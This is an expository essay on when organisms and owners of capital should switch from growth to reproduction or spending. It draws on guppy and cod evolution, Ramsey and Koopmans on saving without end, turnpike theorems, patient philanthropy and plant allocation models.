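Under the rule f′(x) = r + μ, a higher population growth rate r favours smaller adults if nothing else changes. But populations often grow because food is plentiful or deaths are few, and both conditions favour larger adults. Charnov (2009), in *Optimal (plastic) life histories in growing versus stable populations*, compared the best life histories in the two cases and found the change in adult size hard to predict. The change in reproductive effort is clearer. Effort should be 1 + rE times as high in the growing population as in the stable one, where E is the average adult lifespan. If the population grows at 10% a year and adults live for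 five years on average, effort should be one and a half times as high.

An older theory, r- and K-selection, made bolder predictions. In 1970 the ecologist Eric Pianka proposed that animals in uncrowded, fast-growing populations would evolve to be small and breed early, while those in crowded populations would evolve to be large and breed late. Reznick and colleagues describe a test in which Mueller's group kept some fruit-fly populations sparse and others crowded. The crowded lines evolved larvae that fed faster and competed better, but did not evolve the whole life history Pianka had predicted.

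### Guppies above the waterfall

Trinidad's mountain streams allow an unusually direct test of how death rates affect when animals mature. In the lower reaches, guppies live with pike cichlids and other predators, some of which prefer large, mature guppies. Waterfalls keep these predators out of the upper reaches, where the only other fish is a killifish that sometimes eats guppies. Guppies from the dangerous sites mature younger and smaller and put more resources into each litter, and these differences are genetic.

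In 1976 John Endler moved guppies from below a waterfall on a tributary of the Aripo River to a stretch above it that had no guppies. Eleven years later, David Reznick, Heather Bryga and Endler compared the descendants with fish from the original site, publishing the results in 1990. Reznick explains in an interview (*Revisiting Reznick et al. 1990*, Sridhar 2017) that they collected wild females from both sites and raised two generations in the laboratory before measuring anything. This removed the effects of the streams and of the mothers' condition, leaving genetic differences. *Evaluation of the Rate of Evolution in Natural Populations of Guppies* (Reznick, Shaw and colleagues, 1997) gives these averages, from 22 to 30 fish of each sex from each site.

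| Trait | Original site, with predators | Transplanted, after about 18 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Male age at maturity | 48.6 days | 58.2 days |
| Male weight at maturity | 67.5 mg | 76.1 mg |
| Female age at first litter | 85.6 days | 93.5 days |
| Female weight at first litter | 162.3 mg | 189.2 mg |

The transplanted fish also had fewer, larger offspring per litter and put less into reproduction early in life. A second transplant, on the El Cedro River, had a similar effect. After only four years, males there matured 12 days later than males from the original site. Females showed no significant change until a test at seven and a half years.

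These results seemed to confirm that safer adults evolve to mature later. But Reznick tracked individually marked fish and found that predators raised the death rate by about the same amount in every size class. If nothing limits a population, such a uniform increase should not affect when fish mature. Reznick told Sridhar that the explanation based on age-specific deaths did not hold up, and that the indirect effects of predators matter more. Without predators, guppies become crowded and deplete their food. Experiments in the streams showed that crowding reduces their fertility or the survival of their young. Under those conditions, theory predicts that even uniform extra deaths favour earlier maturity.

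Timing can distinguish the two explanations. Guppies should evolve fastest just after a transplant if lower mortality alone drives the change, but only after numbers have built up if crowding is the cause. Reznick, Bassar and colleagues put between 38 and 64 pairs of guppies into each of four predator-free streams in 2008 and 2009 (*Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks Predict the Time Course of Rapid Life-History Evolution*, 2019). They counted the fish monthly and tested laboratory-born grandchildren every year. The age and size at which males matured changed only after a lag, which coincided with rising population density. This is good evidence that crowding plays a large part.

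Predators can still have some direct effect. In *Artificial selection for adult predation survival affects life history and morphology*, De Waele, Vega-Trejo and colleagues bred from adult guppies that had survived exposure to predators. The resulting lines had larger broods early in life, as wild guppies from dangerous sites do, but they also had larger offspring, whereas offspring at those sites are smaller.

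### Cod under heavy fishing

Fishing raises the death rate of the large fish that predators often leave alone. Northern cod off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland collapsed under heavy fishing in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Canada closed the fishery in July 1992. The age at which half the females were mature fell from about six years in the mid-1980s to about five in the mid-1990s.

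Such a drop can happen without evolution. When fishing leaves more food for the survivors, they grow faster, and fast-growing fish usually mature younger. The average age at maturity can also fall because few old fish survive. *Maturation trends indicative of rapid evolution preceded the collapse of northern cod* (Olsen, Heino and colleagues, 2004) separated these effects from any evolution by estimating the chance that an immature fish of a given age and length would mature within the year. The
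 study used 10,778 females aged three to six, caught in research surveys between 1977 and 2002. Off southern Labrador, a female growing at the average rate had an even chance of maturing at about age six if born in 1980, and at about five if born in 1987. Growth was slow during the collapse, which would normally delay maturity.

The shift in age and size at maturation continued until the fishery closed, then stopped and showed some signs of reversing. *Assessing changes in age and size at maturation in collapsing populations* reports the same pattern for Atlantic cod populations that collapsed and were then closed to directed commercial fishing. The timing supports fishing as the cause, but the evidence is weaker than that from the guppy transplants because there was no unfished control and no breeding experiment to show that the change was genetic. Olsen and colleagues acknowledge that immigration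 from genetically different populations could have contributed, as could social effects on maturation that do not act through growth.

### Terminal investment

The models above assume a death rate that has held for generations, but danger can also change within one lifetime. Suppose an animal with f(x) = x^(3/4) has grown to size 1,000 on the way to 3,160, and its death rate then rises permanently from 0.1 to 0.2. It is already larger than the new best size of 198, so it should stop growing and reproduce at once. The terminal investment hypothesis similarly predicts that animals already breeding should put more into the current attempt as their prospects of future reproduction shrink.

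Threats do not always have this effect, because an animal may improve its chances of survival by saving energy for healing or defence. The dynamic threshold model predicts that animals will put less effort into breeding under a mild threat and more under a severe one. Old or weak animals should make the switch at a lower level of threat, because they have less future breeding to lose. One theoretical objection is that breeding itself damages the body. A model that includes this damage suggests that most threatened animals would do better to reduce their breeding effort.

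Researchers usually test the hypothesis by injecting animals with something harmless, such as dead bacteria, that sets off an immune response. This mimics an infection without making the animal too ill to breed. In one well-known experiment, vaccinated house sparrows were more likely than others to lay a replacement clutch, and their nestlings were heavier. But *The influence of immune challenges on the mean and variance* (Foo, Lagisz and colleagues, 2023) combined 96 papers on 54 species and found no general increase in reproductive investment, which fell by about 4% on average (95% confidence interval from a 9% fall to a 1% rise). The number of offspring and similar measures of output fell by about 9%.

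Old animals increased their investment by about 18% on average, but the interval for that estimate includes zero. The difference between old and young animals was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when Foo and colleagues repeated the analysis with another measure of effect size. *Age, but not an immune challenge, triggers terminal investment*, a study of the Pacific field cricket, likewise found a response to age alone. The evidence therefore supports a modest effect of age better than a general response to danger. However, a harmless injection may be too mild a threat to push most animals over the threshold, in which case we can infer little from the null result about animals close to death.

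### Holdings at risk

Similarly, an agent with resources should spend them earlier if it is likely to lose them. If it owns machines that return 5% a year and can't be sold, a 2% yearly risk of losing everything extends the final phase of spending from 20 years to about 26, and a 4% risk extends it to 40. If the risk is 5% or more, the agent should never reinvest. If it can sell every asset at full value, a risk below 5% is no reason to spend before the deadline, but a risk above 5% is a reason to sell and spend everything immediately.

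If returns diminish as wealth grows, the owner should accumulate until the return on the next unit falls to the yearly risk of losing everything. Losing the same fraction of capital every year leads to the same stopping size when the deadline is far away, but leaves less to spend. In the x^(3/4) example, an owner at size 3,160 who loses a tenth of the capital each year must use three-quarters of production to replace it. An owner who instead faces a 10% yearly risk of total loss can spend all the production for as long as the capital lasts.

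In one way, risk affects timing more directly for owners than for guppies. Extra deaths among guppies may leave δ unchanged because they also slow population growth, but an owner's discount rate includes no population growth rate that could offset a higher risk. Whether the risk depends on wealth matters more. An owner whose wealth pays for better protection may have reason to accumulate for longer, just as small fish have reason to keep growing when size protects them. If wealth attracts thieves or taxes, the owner should stop accumulating sooner, as a cod should stop growing sooner when larger fish are more likely to be caught.

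The impatience people show in experiments is a poor guide to the right discount rate. Tannira and Bettencourt note that mortality alone predicts rates ten to a hundred times lower than researchers observe in humans and animals. An owner who used the observed rate to estimate the risk of loss would stop accumulating far too early.

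## What happens when there is no deadline

The best time for an annual plant to switch from growth to reproduction depends on when frost arrives, but an owner of capital may have no such deadline. If production stays proportional to size and the production rate k is higher than the discount rate δ, there is no optimal time to switch from accumulating to spending.

Suppose the owner starts with one unit of capital, puts everything into growth until date S, and then spends all production for ever. By date S the capital has grown to e^(kS) units. Each unit then yields k a year, and that endless stream is worth k/δ on the day it begins. Discounting back to the start multiplies the total by e^(−δS), so the plan is worth

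(k/δ) e^((k−δ)S).

The exponent is positive, so a later S always gives a higher value. The results below use k = 0.10 and δ = 0.02.

| Switch date S | Value of the plan | Chance of keeping the capital until S, if δ is a yearly risk of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 100 | About 14,900 | 14% |
| 200 | About 44 million | 2% |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

Each year of waiting raises the value by about 8%, however long the owner has already waited. But an owner who always keeps waiting for this reason never spends anything, so the plan is worth nothing. If δ is a risk of loss, the high values come from enormous payoffs that become less likely the longer the owner waits. An owner who plans to wait 200 years has a 98% chance of losing everything first.

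With a deadline, the maximum principle works because λ, the marginal value of size, is known on the last day. At these rates, the best time to switch from accumulating to spending is 11.2 years before the end of any plan longer than that. Moving the deadline back delays the switch by the same amount, so the best plans get closer to never spending, which is the worst plan. Allowing the capital to be sold doesn't help, because the value of selling at date S, e^((k−δ)S), also rises without limit.

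Philosophers know the same puzzle from Landesman's 1995 article on when to terminate a charitable trust. Postponing termination makes greater gains possible, so no choice has the greatest value, according to the *Infinity in ethics* entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Saving without end

Economists met this difficulty when they asked how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, considered a community that lives for ever, and gave its later enjoyment the same weight as its present enjoyment on the ground that discounting is "ethically indefensible". Over endless time, many different plans give an infinite total, so the totals cannot rank them. Ramsey therefore assumed a ceiling on the rate of enjoyment, called Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. Under that plan,

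saving × marginal utility = Bliss − present enjoyment,

where marginal utility is the enjoyment that one more pound of spending would bring.

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave a short argument for the rule. Suppose the community saves z pounds a year. If it saves one pound less this year, it enjoys that pound now but reaches every later stage 1/z of a year late. It therefore has 1/z of a year less at Bliss and 1/z of a year more at its present level. At the best rate of saving, the gain from spending the extra pound equals this loss.

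Ramsey gives the example of a family with an income of £500 a year. Its enjoyment is 3 when it spends £200 a year and 8 at Bliss, and at £200, spending another pound adds about 1/60. Saving the remaining £300 satisfies the rule, since 300/60 = 8 − 3. That is 60% of income, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest, but the family still spends something every year.

The ceiling on enjoyment keeps this plan from requiring endless saving, but population growth can undo that. *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, a Nobel lecture (Koopmans, 1975), first describes an economy with a constant population, diminishing returns to capital and a positive discount rate. Capital moves towards the size at which f′(x) = δ, where the organism with diminishing returns stopped growing. The organism grows at full speed until it reaches that size, but the economy slows down as it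 approaches, because people suffer more from a large cut in consumption than they gain from an equal increase later.

If the population grows at 3% a year and everyone's satisfaction counts equally, no best plan exists unless the discount rate is at least 3%. Suppose one more unit of capital also earns 3% a year. If one person gives up a unit of consumption and the community invests it, a century later there are about 20 units for 20 times as many people, so one person's sacrifice gives the same benefit to 20 people. After another century it would give that benefit to about 400, so the community always does better to wait. *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell, 2005) uses Koopmans's own name for this result, "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

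An earlier version appeared in 1965 in Koopmans's *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. Koopmans found that a planner can manage without discounting by counting each generation's average satisfaction equally, regardless of the generation's size. But this gives a person in a large generation less weight than a person in a small one. Koopmans concluded that, because the future has no fixed end, mathematics limits which ethical principles a planner can consistently apply.

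Rendall (2018) disputes that conclusion in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, arguing that endless saving could never trap a society that gives the future equal weight, and that the real problem is that such a society cannot foresee the end of the world. The model supports the second point. If the owner in the table knew the last date, the calculated switch would come 11.2 years before it.

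### The turnpike

Economists also studied long plans that do have an end. In 1958 Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow considered an economy with several kinds of capital, in which one mix of capital grows faster than any other. A planner who wants a different mix at the end should still move to the fastest-growing one first, stay there for most of the plan, and change the mix near the end. They compared this to using a turnpike, a fast toll road "paralleled by a network of minor roads" (quoted in Trélat and Zuazua, 2025, *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*). The minor roads may be best on a short trip, but on a long one it is better to drive out of the way to reach the turnpike.

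Later theorems made this exact for many control problems. Trélat and Zuazua prove a version for linear systems in which costs rise with the square of the distance from a target. At time t in a plan of length T, the distance between the best path and the turnpike is at most a constant times

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)),

where neither ν nor the constant depends on T. The first term is large only near the start and the second only near the end. If ν is 0.1 a year and the plan lasts 200 years, both terms are below 0.0001 at the midpoint. Making the plan longer therefore lengthens the middle and leaves the two ends almost unchanged.

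A fishery is a simple example in which the turnpike is a steady fish stock. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) uses a model in which the stock would settle at a density of 5 without fishing, and the best density to maintain is 2.75. If the stock starts at 0.5, the manager should not fish until it reaches 2.75, then fish at the rate that holds it there, and finally fish as hard as possible just before the end. If the stock starts at 4.5, the manager should fish hard at first, but the rest of the plan is the same.

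Removing the deadline from the fishery does little harm, because the manager collects a catch every day on the turnpike and can stay on it forever. In the model with k above δ, the turnpike is growth, so the owner collects nothing until leaving it. A turnpike theorem can therefore justify continued growth while a deadline is distant, but it can't determine when to stop if there is no deadline. It also implies that owners with very different final aims can follow almost the same path for most of a long plan.

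### What restores an answer

A real deadline determines the best plan, but if the planner merely chooses the deadline, the best plan depends on that choice. At k = 0.10 and δ = 0.02, the best plan for a century is worth about 1,220, and the best plan for two centuries is worth about 3,000 times as much. A planner who reached the first deadline would therefore want to move it. Koopmans found that imposing a horizon of a century on the growing population produced an "irrational and arbitrary pile-up of consumption" in the last years. Knowing that the world will end someday doesn't help either if the chance is the same every year, because δ already includes that chance.

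Diminishing returns can set a stopping size for growth without a deadline, but only if the return on the next unit eventually falls to the discount rate, δ. If an owner's return falls from 10% on small holdings to 3% on large ones and then stays there, waiting is still better than spending at every size when the discount rate is 2%. Similarly, in Koopmans's growing population, each new worker makes additional capital useful, so returns for the whole economy need not fall as capital accumulates. On the largest scale, though, the speed of light would eventually slow the proportional growth of an expanding civilization.

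Satisfaction that rises ever more slowly with spending changes the plan itself, since spending a little in many years then gives more satisfaction than spending the same amount all at once. Ramsey's equations lead to a condition now known as the Keynes–Ramsey rule. A unit of wealth can bring its marginal utility now, or grow at rate k for a short time and bring the marginal utility of that later date, discounted at rate δ. On the best plan the two are equal, so marginal utility falls at the rate k − δ. If a 1% rise in spending lowers marginal utility by η%, it follows that

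growth rate of spending = (k − δ)/η.

With no deadline, an owner who lives off returns to capital should spend a constant share of wealth every year. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives this share as (kη − k + δ)/η, in the notation used here. For k = 0.10 and δ = 0.02, the formula gives the following plans.

| η | Share of wealth spent each year | Yearly growth of wealth and spending |
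|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 4% |
| 1 | 2% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| 0.8 or less | No best plan | No best plan |

So the rise in satisfaction must slow fast enough as spending increases, with η above 1 − δ/k. At η = 0.8 the rise still slows, but the formula gives a share of zero and the owner again waits for ever. With no discounting, η must be above 1, so satisfaction approaches a ceiling, as in Ramsey's model.

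The rule calls for spending at every date because these formulas make the first unit of spending extremely valuable. If the first unit is only moderately valuable, the best plan can start with a period of pure growth, followed by both spending and investment. The economist Philip Trammell describes such a plan for a charitable fund in the discussion *Phil Trammell: the case for ignoring the world's current problems*. Under his plan, the fund should invest until the gains from further investment balance risks such as extinction and expropriation, then divide its money between spending and investment to keep those gains and risks in balance.

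The remaining remedy is to fix a date in advance. This guarantees that something gets spent if the owner keeps to it, but it doesn't make any date the best one, and when the date arrives the owner will have the same reason to wait as before. After 100 years, each unit of capital is again worth 5 if the owner switches at once and about 14,900 if the owner waits another century.

Shiell proposes a contract between generations instead of a deadline. The contract rules out any path on which consumption per person ever falls. Since a splurge must end in a fall, nobody has a reason to save for one. Consumption then rises steadily towards the highest level per person that can last indefinitely, and a best path exists even though the population is growing and there is no discounting. But later generations must not consume more than that level, even when they could. Ramsey also needed later generations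 to cooperate, and assumed that none of them would selfishly consume the savings.

### Patient philanthropy

Donors face this problem when they decide whether to give now or invest and give later. Moller (2006), in *Should We Let People Starve – For Now?*, sets out how a few modest assumptions can favour delay. These are that future lives count as much as present ones, that people who need help will still exist, that saving a life will become cheaper in real terms, and that donors can increase their wealth in the meantime. Moller aims to explain the argument, not to defend it. The argument for delay applies again every year unless one of these assumptions eventually fails.

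Other donors can give a fund a reason to wait even when it would otherwise start spending immediately. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders who value the same public good but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest settings, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later.

Suppose, for example, that two funds hold 100 each and earn 5% a year. The impatient funder discounts at 5% and the patient one at 1%, and the good they do depends on the logarithm of their combined spending, so that η = 1. If each were the only funder, the impatient one would start by spending 5 a year and the patient one 1. If both fix their schedules at the outset, the impatient funder spends 6 a year and the patient funder spends nothing, because money added now would do less good, by the patient funder's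 standards, than money saved for later. The impatient fund runs out after about 36 years. By then the patient fund has grown to 600, and the patient funder starts spending 1% of it a year, which is again 6.

The wait is longer for a small fund. If B_I and B_P are the starting budgets of the impatient and patient funders, and δ_I and δ_P their discount rates, the patient funder in this example starts spending after

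(1/δ_I) ln(1 + δ_I B_I / (δ_P B_P))

years. A patient funder with 1 unit against the other's 99 waits 124 years, until the fund has grown to about 496. A law that forced it to pay out 5% a year would keep the fund at 1 for ever. Trammell finds that the payoff from acting patiently, relative to acting on a higher discount rate, typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the initial money shrinks. This bears on proposals to make charitable funds pay out a minimum amount each year. Impatient funders have an advantage of their own if they can move first, since they can spend early and leave the later years to the patient.

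The result depends on one funder being more patient than the other. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* objects that a large funder with the same values and beliefs as the patient one should already be spending at the rate both consider best. The result also requires the funders to want the same thing. If the large funder neglects something the patient one values, the first money spent on it may do a great deal of good now, and the patient funder loses its reason to wait for the other fund to run out.

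A long wait also works only if the fund survives and its managers keep its original aims. If the patient funder's 1% discount rate is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends both the funds and the good they pay for, the small fund has a 29% chance of lasting until it starts to spend.

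## When organisms grow and reproduce at the same time

Ramsey's savers spend something every year while their wealth is still growing, and many organisms similarly reproduce while they are still growing. In the data that Wenk and Falster collected, European beech trees first reproduced at a height of about 15 metres, when they put about 9% of their surplus energy into reproduction. They kept growing after that, as many fish do, and the share rose to 43%. The linear model rules this out because its schedule is all-or-nothing. Several of its assumptions can fail in ways that make a period of both growth and reproduction best, even if the length of the season is certain.

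### Diminishing returns

In the linear model, every gram of seed is worth the same, however much seed the plant makes that day. If seedlings from the same day's seeds instead crowd one another, so that four times as much seed gives only twice as many survivors, the payoff from each day is proportional to the square root of that day's seed production.

Consider a day on which the plant makes one gram of new tissue. If a share u goes to seeds, and a gram of leaf has the future value λ, the day is worth

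√u + λ(1 − u).

When λ is 1, making only leaves or only seeds is worth 1, but putting a quarter into seeds is worth 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. The best share to put into seeds is 1/(4λ²), up to a maximum of 1. It is a sixteenth when λ is 2, and the plant should make only seeds once λ has fallen to ½. Plotted against the share put into seeds, the payoff is a curve with a peak instead of the linear model's straight line, and the peak moves from growth towards seeds as the season passes.

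For the whole season, the maximum principle gives a best seed output of ukx = 1/(4λ²). While the plant is also growing, λ falls at the proportional rate k, so seed output rises at the rate 2k. This is the Keynes–Ramsey rule with η = ½ and no discounting. Growth stops 1/k before the end, exactly as in the linear model. At a time s before growth stops, the best share is

u = 1/(2e^(ks) − 1).

With k = 1, T = 10 and a starting size of 1, the schedule is as follows.

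| Time | Share of production going to seeds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 7 | 7% |
| 8 | 23% |
| 8.5 | 44% |
| 9 to 10 | 100% |

The plant stops growing at a size of about 4,050, half the size the linear plant reaches. Its payoff is 127, compared with 109 for the best schedule with a single complete switch.

As in the Keynes–Ramsey plans, the first small amount of output is so valuable that the plant makes a few seeds from the first day. Johansson and colleagues consider this unrealistic and cap the return on the first units of reproduction. If the cap is p per gram, the plant should grow without reproducing until λ falls to p, when the mixed period starts.

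Returns on reproductive effort diminish when eggs from one mother compete for resources, or when a water flea runs out of space in its brood chamber. As the cactus *Opuntia imbricata* puts more into reproduction, insects cause a larger share of its flowers to abort. Returns can also increase with effort. Pollinators prefer the larger flowers of some plants in the agave family, which favours one huge flowering. A fixed cost of reproduction has a similar effect.

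Crowding leads to a mixed period here because it depends on how fast the plant reproduces. Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* that if only the total crop matters, diminishing returns change nothing when the plant's lifetime is fixed. On a plot with room for few seedlings, 100 seeds may be only slightly better than 50, but the plant should still use the schedule that gives the most seed. Crowding that depends on the total crop can favour mixed growth only when lifetimes vary at random.

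### When breeding raises the risk of death

The linear model also assumes that breeding has no effect on survival. To drop this assumption, let E be the organism's production, b(uE) its rate of producing offspring, q(u) its death rate, and V all the reproduction it can still expect. At each moment the best u maximizes

b(uE) + λ(1 − u)E − q(u)V.

The middle term is a straight line in u, so the shapes of the other two determine whether a mixture can be best. Suppose that offspring are proportional to effort but the death rate is q₀ + cu². The best share is then

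u = (1 − λ)E/(2cV),

up to a maximum of 1. It is zero until λ falls below 1, and it then rises gradually, because a little reproduction adds hardly any danger. Fish may face a cost of this kind. Small gonads do little harm, but above a certain size they can interfere with organs that the fish needs to survive. Salmon face the opposite kind of cost. A salmon that migrates upriver to lay a few eggs has already taken most of the risk, so it may as well lay as many as it can.

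### Twelve life histories

Johansson and colleagues used a model of this kind to find the possible shapes of the best schedule. In their model, production is proportional to size raised to the power ¾, and the organism has no fixed deadline. They varied how sharply the fecundity and mortality curves bend, and used dynamic programming to calculate the best allocation at each size.

As an organism gets larger, the share of production it puts into reproduction can jump from zero, or rise from zero at an accelerating or decelerating rate. That share can then reach 100% with a jump, at an accelerating rate or at a decelerating rate, or it can level off below 100%. Combining the three starts with the four finishes gives twelve life histories. Three clearly have determinate growth and three clearly have indeterminate growth. Johansson and colleagues regard the choice of label for the other six as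 somewhat arbitrary.

When returns on reproductive effort diminish and the death rate rises faster and faster with effort, the best schedule is always a gradual shift from growth to reproduction. When returns increase and the death rate rises more and more slowly, the organism should switch completely from growth to reproduction, and only once. If only one of the two conditions for a gradual shift holds, reproductive effort can jump to an intermediate level and then increase slowly.

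Few studies have measured these curves directly, but growth data provide some evidence. Johansson and colleagues cite estimates for several Atlantic fish in which reproductive energy rises with a higher power of body size than surplus energy does. The two powers differ by less than one, so the share of surplus energy going to reproduction rises with size, but at a decreasing rate. The model also predicts a strong correlation between maximum size and lifespan among species that switch completely from growth to reproduction, but not among those that switch gradually.

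### Bottlenecks in making tissue

A plant in the linear model can turn any amount of sugar into seeds immediately. *Gradual transition from vegetative to reproductive growth is optimal* (Kozłowski and Ziółko, 1988) drops this assumption by limiting how fast the reproductive parts can grow. If young fruits can absorb only a little sugar each day, for example, the plant has to start them early and can use the rest for leaves.

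Another kind of bottleneck appears when tissue needs two resources. In the model of McMorris and Ledder (2025), in *Optimal allocation of two resources in annual plants*, shoots capture carbon and roots absorb nitrogen. If carbon and nitrogen reach the shoots at rates A and B, each measured by the growth it could support, the shoots grow at the rate

(A²B + AB²)/(A² + AB + B²).

With A = B = 1, the rate is 0.67. Doubling the carbon raises it only to 0.86, because nitrogen is now in short supply. Fruits in the model need only carbon, and every unit of carbon makes one unit of fruit.

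The best schedule has four phases:

1. The plant makes only shoots or only roots, whichever it lacks.
2. It makes shoots and roots together.
3. It makes shoots and fruits together.
4. It makes only fruits.

An earlier model by Yoh Iwasa and Jonathan Roughgarden, which tracked only carbon, had no phase in which the plant made shoots and fruits at the same time. Such a phase is best here because an extra gram of carbon adds less than a gram of shoot, and only a third of a gram when A = B. In that case, the plant should divide its carbon between shoots and fruits if a gram of shoot is worth three grams of fruit. As the value of shoots falls, the plant puts less carbon into them. In a season of length 10 with k = 1, it stops making shoots at time 9, which is also the linear model's switch time.

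McMorris and Ledder ran the model for plants with very different starting sizes, chosen so that each plant would produce 900 units of fruit. One plant began with 17 units of shoots and 84 of roots, another with 49 and 29. Both ended with about 223 units of shoots and 112 of roots. The runs used a nitrogen requirement that exaggerates the phases to make them easier to see, so the length of the mixed phase is not a firm prediction. The model also assumes that fruits need no nitrogen, which fits watermelon better than cocklebur, whose seeds are rich in nitrogen.

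Growth and reproduction may not be separate activities. Fox (1992), in *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation*, traces the prediction that plants either grow or reproduce, but never both at once, to the assumption that vegetative and reproductive parts develop independently. Where flowers form on new shoots, for instance, a plant cannot produce many more flowers without some further growth.

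### Lost leaves and multiple switches

Leaves in the simplest model last all season. In Yamamura, Fujita and colleagues (2007), in *Optimal phenology of annual plants under grazing pressure*, animals eat a fraction ℓ of the leaves and a fraction m of the seeds each day, and production f(x) has diminishing returns to size. Given enough time, the plant should grow until

f′(x) = ℓ − m

and then hold that size for a while. At that point, the extra production from a gram of leaf exactly makes up for the faster loss of leaves, so leaves and seeds remain equally valuable. This is a singular arc, which cannot occur in the linear model.

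In an example with f(x) = x^0.8, a plant starts at size 0.1, loses 20% of its leaves and 2% of its seeds each day, and has a season of 120 days. Under their equations, it only grows until about day 52. It then stays at a size of about 1,730 until day 109, using 89% of its production to replace leaves and 11% to make seeds. For the last 11 days it makes only seeds. If production is instead proportional to size, f′(x) is the same at every size and the schedule is bang-bang again.

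Heavy losses at particular times can make a plant switch between growing leaves and making seeds more than once, as King and Roughgarden showed in *Multiple switches between vegetative and reproductive growth in annual plants* (1982). Suppose that a plant with k = 0.4 has a 20-day season, and that a herd eats 97% of its leaves on day 10 but leaves the seeds alone. Just after the herd passes, a gram of leaf can still lead to about 20 grams of seed. Just before, it can lead to only 3% of that, or 0.6 grams, which is less than the gram of seed the plant could have made instead. The plant does best if it grows leaves until day 9, makes seeds until the herd comes, grows leaves again until day 17.5, and then makes seeds until the end. If more than about 5% of the leaves survived the herd, the early batch of seeds would not be worthwhile, and the plant would switch only once, as it does when it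 loses no leaves.

### Seasons and storage

Perennials can also save sugar for the following year. *Optimal allocation patterns and optimal seed mass of a perennial plant* (Mironchenko and Kozłowski, 2011) models a plant that first puts all its sugar into a store, from which it can later build leaves or seeds. If stored sugar never decays and the plant cannot die early, it loses nothing by saving, so it should breed only once, at the end of its life.

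Storage losses change this. In one run, a plant with an eight-year lifespan loses stored sugar at a rate of 0.15 a month. It spends its first few years only growing and refilling its store. Each year after that, it regrows its leaves from the store, starting before winter ends, then makes seeds, and then refills the store. A death rate of 0.03 a month without storage losses has a similar effect. The plant switches completely from one activity to the next, but anyone who measured it once a year would record both new leaves and new seeds.

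This plant's peak size stays constant for several years after it starts to breed, just as the grazed annual stays the same size while making seeds. Both plants replace lost tissue without growing larger. Such losses can therefore explain why a plant makes leaves and seeds in the same year, but not why a beech keeps getting taller.

### What perennial plants do

Wenk and Falster avoid this confusion by subtracting what an organism uses to replace lost tissue before they calculate the share that goes to reproduction. They found two species that switched completely from growth to reproduction. In three others, the share rose to its maximum within a few years, and in eight it climbed more slowly to a plateau. It kept rising throughout life in five cases and fell late in life in three. Some species appear in more than one group because their populations differed.

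| Plant | Pattern | Share at first reproduction | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tachigali vasquezii*, a tree | Complete switch | 100% | 100% |
| *Lupinus arboreus*, a shrub | Quick rise to a maximum | 21% | 26% |
| *Vaccinium corymbosum*, a blueberry | Rise, then decline | 25% | 53% |
| *Astrocaryum mexicanum*, a palm | Slow rise to a plateau | 5% | 70% |
| *Quercus sessilifolia*, an oak | Rise throughout life | 3% | 63% |

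Long-lived plants tended to start with a low share, but Wenk and Falster found no clear link between lifespan and the highest share a plant reached. They classified the patterns by eye because they had too little data for a statistical test. The late declines match none of Johansson's twelve types, but a model in which bodies accumulate damage predicts them.

We cannot tell from a gradual pattern alone which mechanism caused it, or even whether a gradual schedule is best. In the linear model with k = 1 and T = 10, a plant that splits its production evenly between growth and reproduction from time 8.8 to 9.2 loses only about 2% of its crop. Mironchenko and Kozłowski found similarly small losses in their model, so they do not expect perfectly sharp switches in nature. Silva, Hansson and Johansson (2024), in *Phenological evolution in annual plants under light competition*, still use a single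 complete switch as an approximation for annuals. But in the linear model, a plant that splits its production evenly from 8.5 to 9.5 loses 11%. Weak selection may therefore explain a short overlap in an annual plant, but it is a poor explanation for trees that grow and fruit together for decades.

### Spending a little at a time

An owner of capital should also spend gradually if spending a lot at once is wasteful, perhaps because a charity has only a few good projects each year. Suppose the good done each year grows with the square root of spending, so that spending four times as much does only twice as much good. The owner does not discount the future, has machines that return 5% a year and cannot be sold, and must finish spending by year 100. The owner should then spend about 1% of income at the start, 7% after 40 years, 23% after 60 and all of it from year 80. If the good done were proportional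 to spending, the owner should spend nothing until year 80. The owner spends earlier under the square root only because smaller yearly amounts do more good per unit.

The change is greater for an owner who can sell every asset at full value, and who in the linear case would spend nothing until the last day. With the square root, the best plan with τ years left is to spend a fraction

k/(e^(kτ) − 1)

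of wealth per year. At a 5% return, this is 0.03% with a century left and 2.9% with 20 years left.

Both plans still need a deadline, because η = ½ is too low for a best plan to exist without one. The waste must also depend on the rate of spending. If the good done depends only on the total ever spent, the owner should keep to the linear schedule, even if each extra unit does less good than the one before. If a project does nothing below some minimum size, it can be better to save for one large payment than to spend a little every year.

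## Uncertain endings and bet-hedging

Most of the schedules so far end on a known date, but frost and drought come early in some years and late in others. Losses to grazing average out within a large lineage and act like a discount rate, because a grazer kills some plants and misses their neighbours, whereas an early frost ends the season for every plant in the valley at once.

Suppose a plant leaves an average of 1.3 descendants in a good year and 0.75 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. If each plant has good and bad years independently of the others, about half of them do well each year, and a large lineage multiplies by the average, 1.025, growing about 12-fold over a century. If all the plants have their good and bad years together, a century with fifty of each shrinks the lineage to (1.3 × 0.75)^50, or about 0.28, of its original size. Munch uses these growth rates to show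 that a population can die out even though its average growth rate is above 1.

When everyone shares the same luck, long-run growth follows the geometric mean of the yearly growth rates. If good years have probability p and growth rate λ_g, and bad years have growth rate λ_b, the geometric mean G is

G = λ_g^p × λ_b^(1−p).

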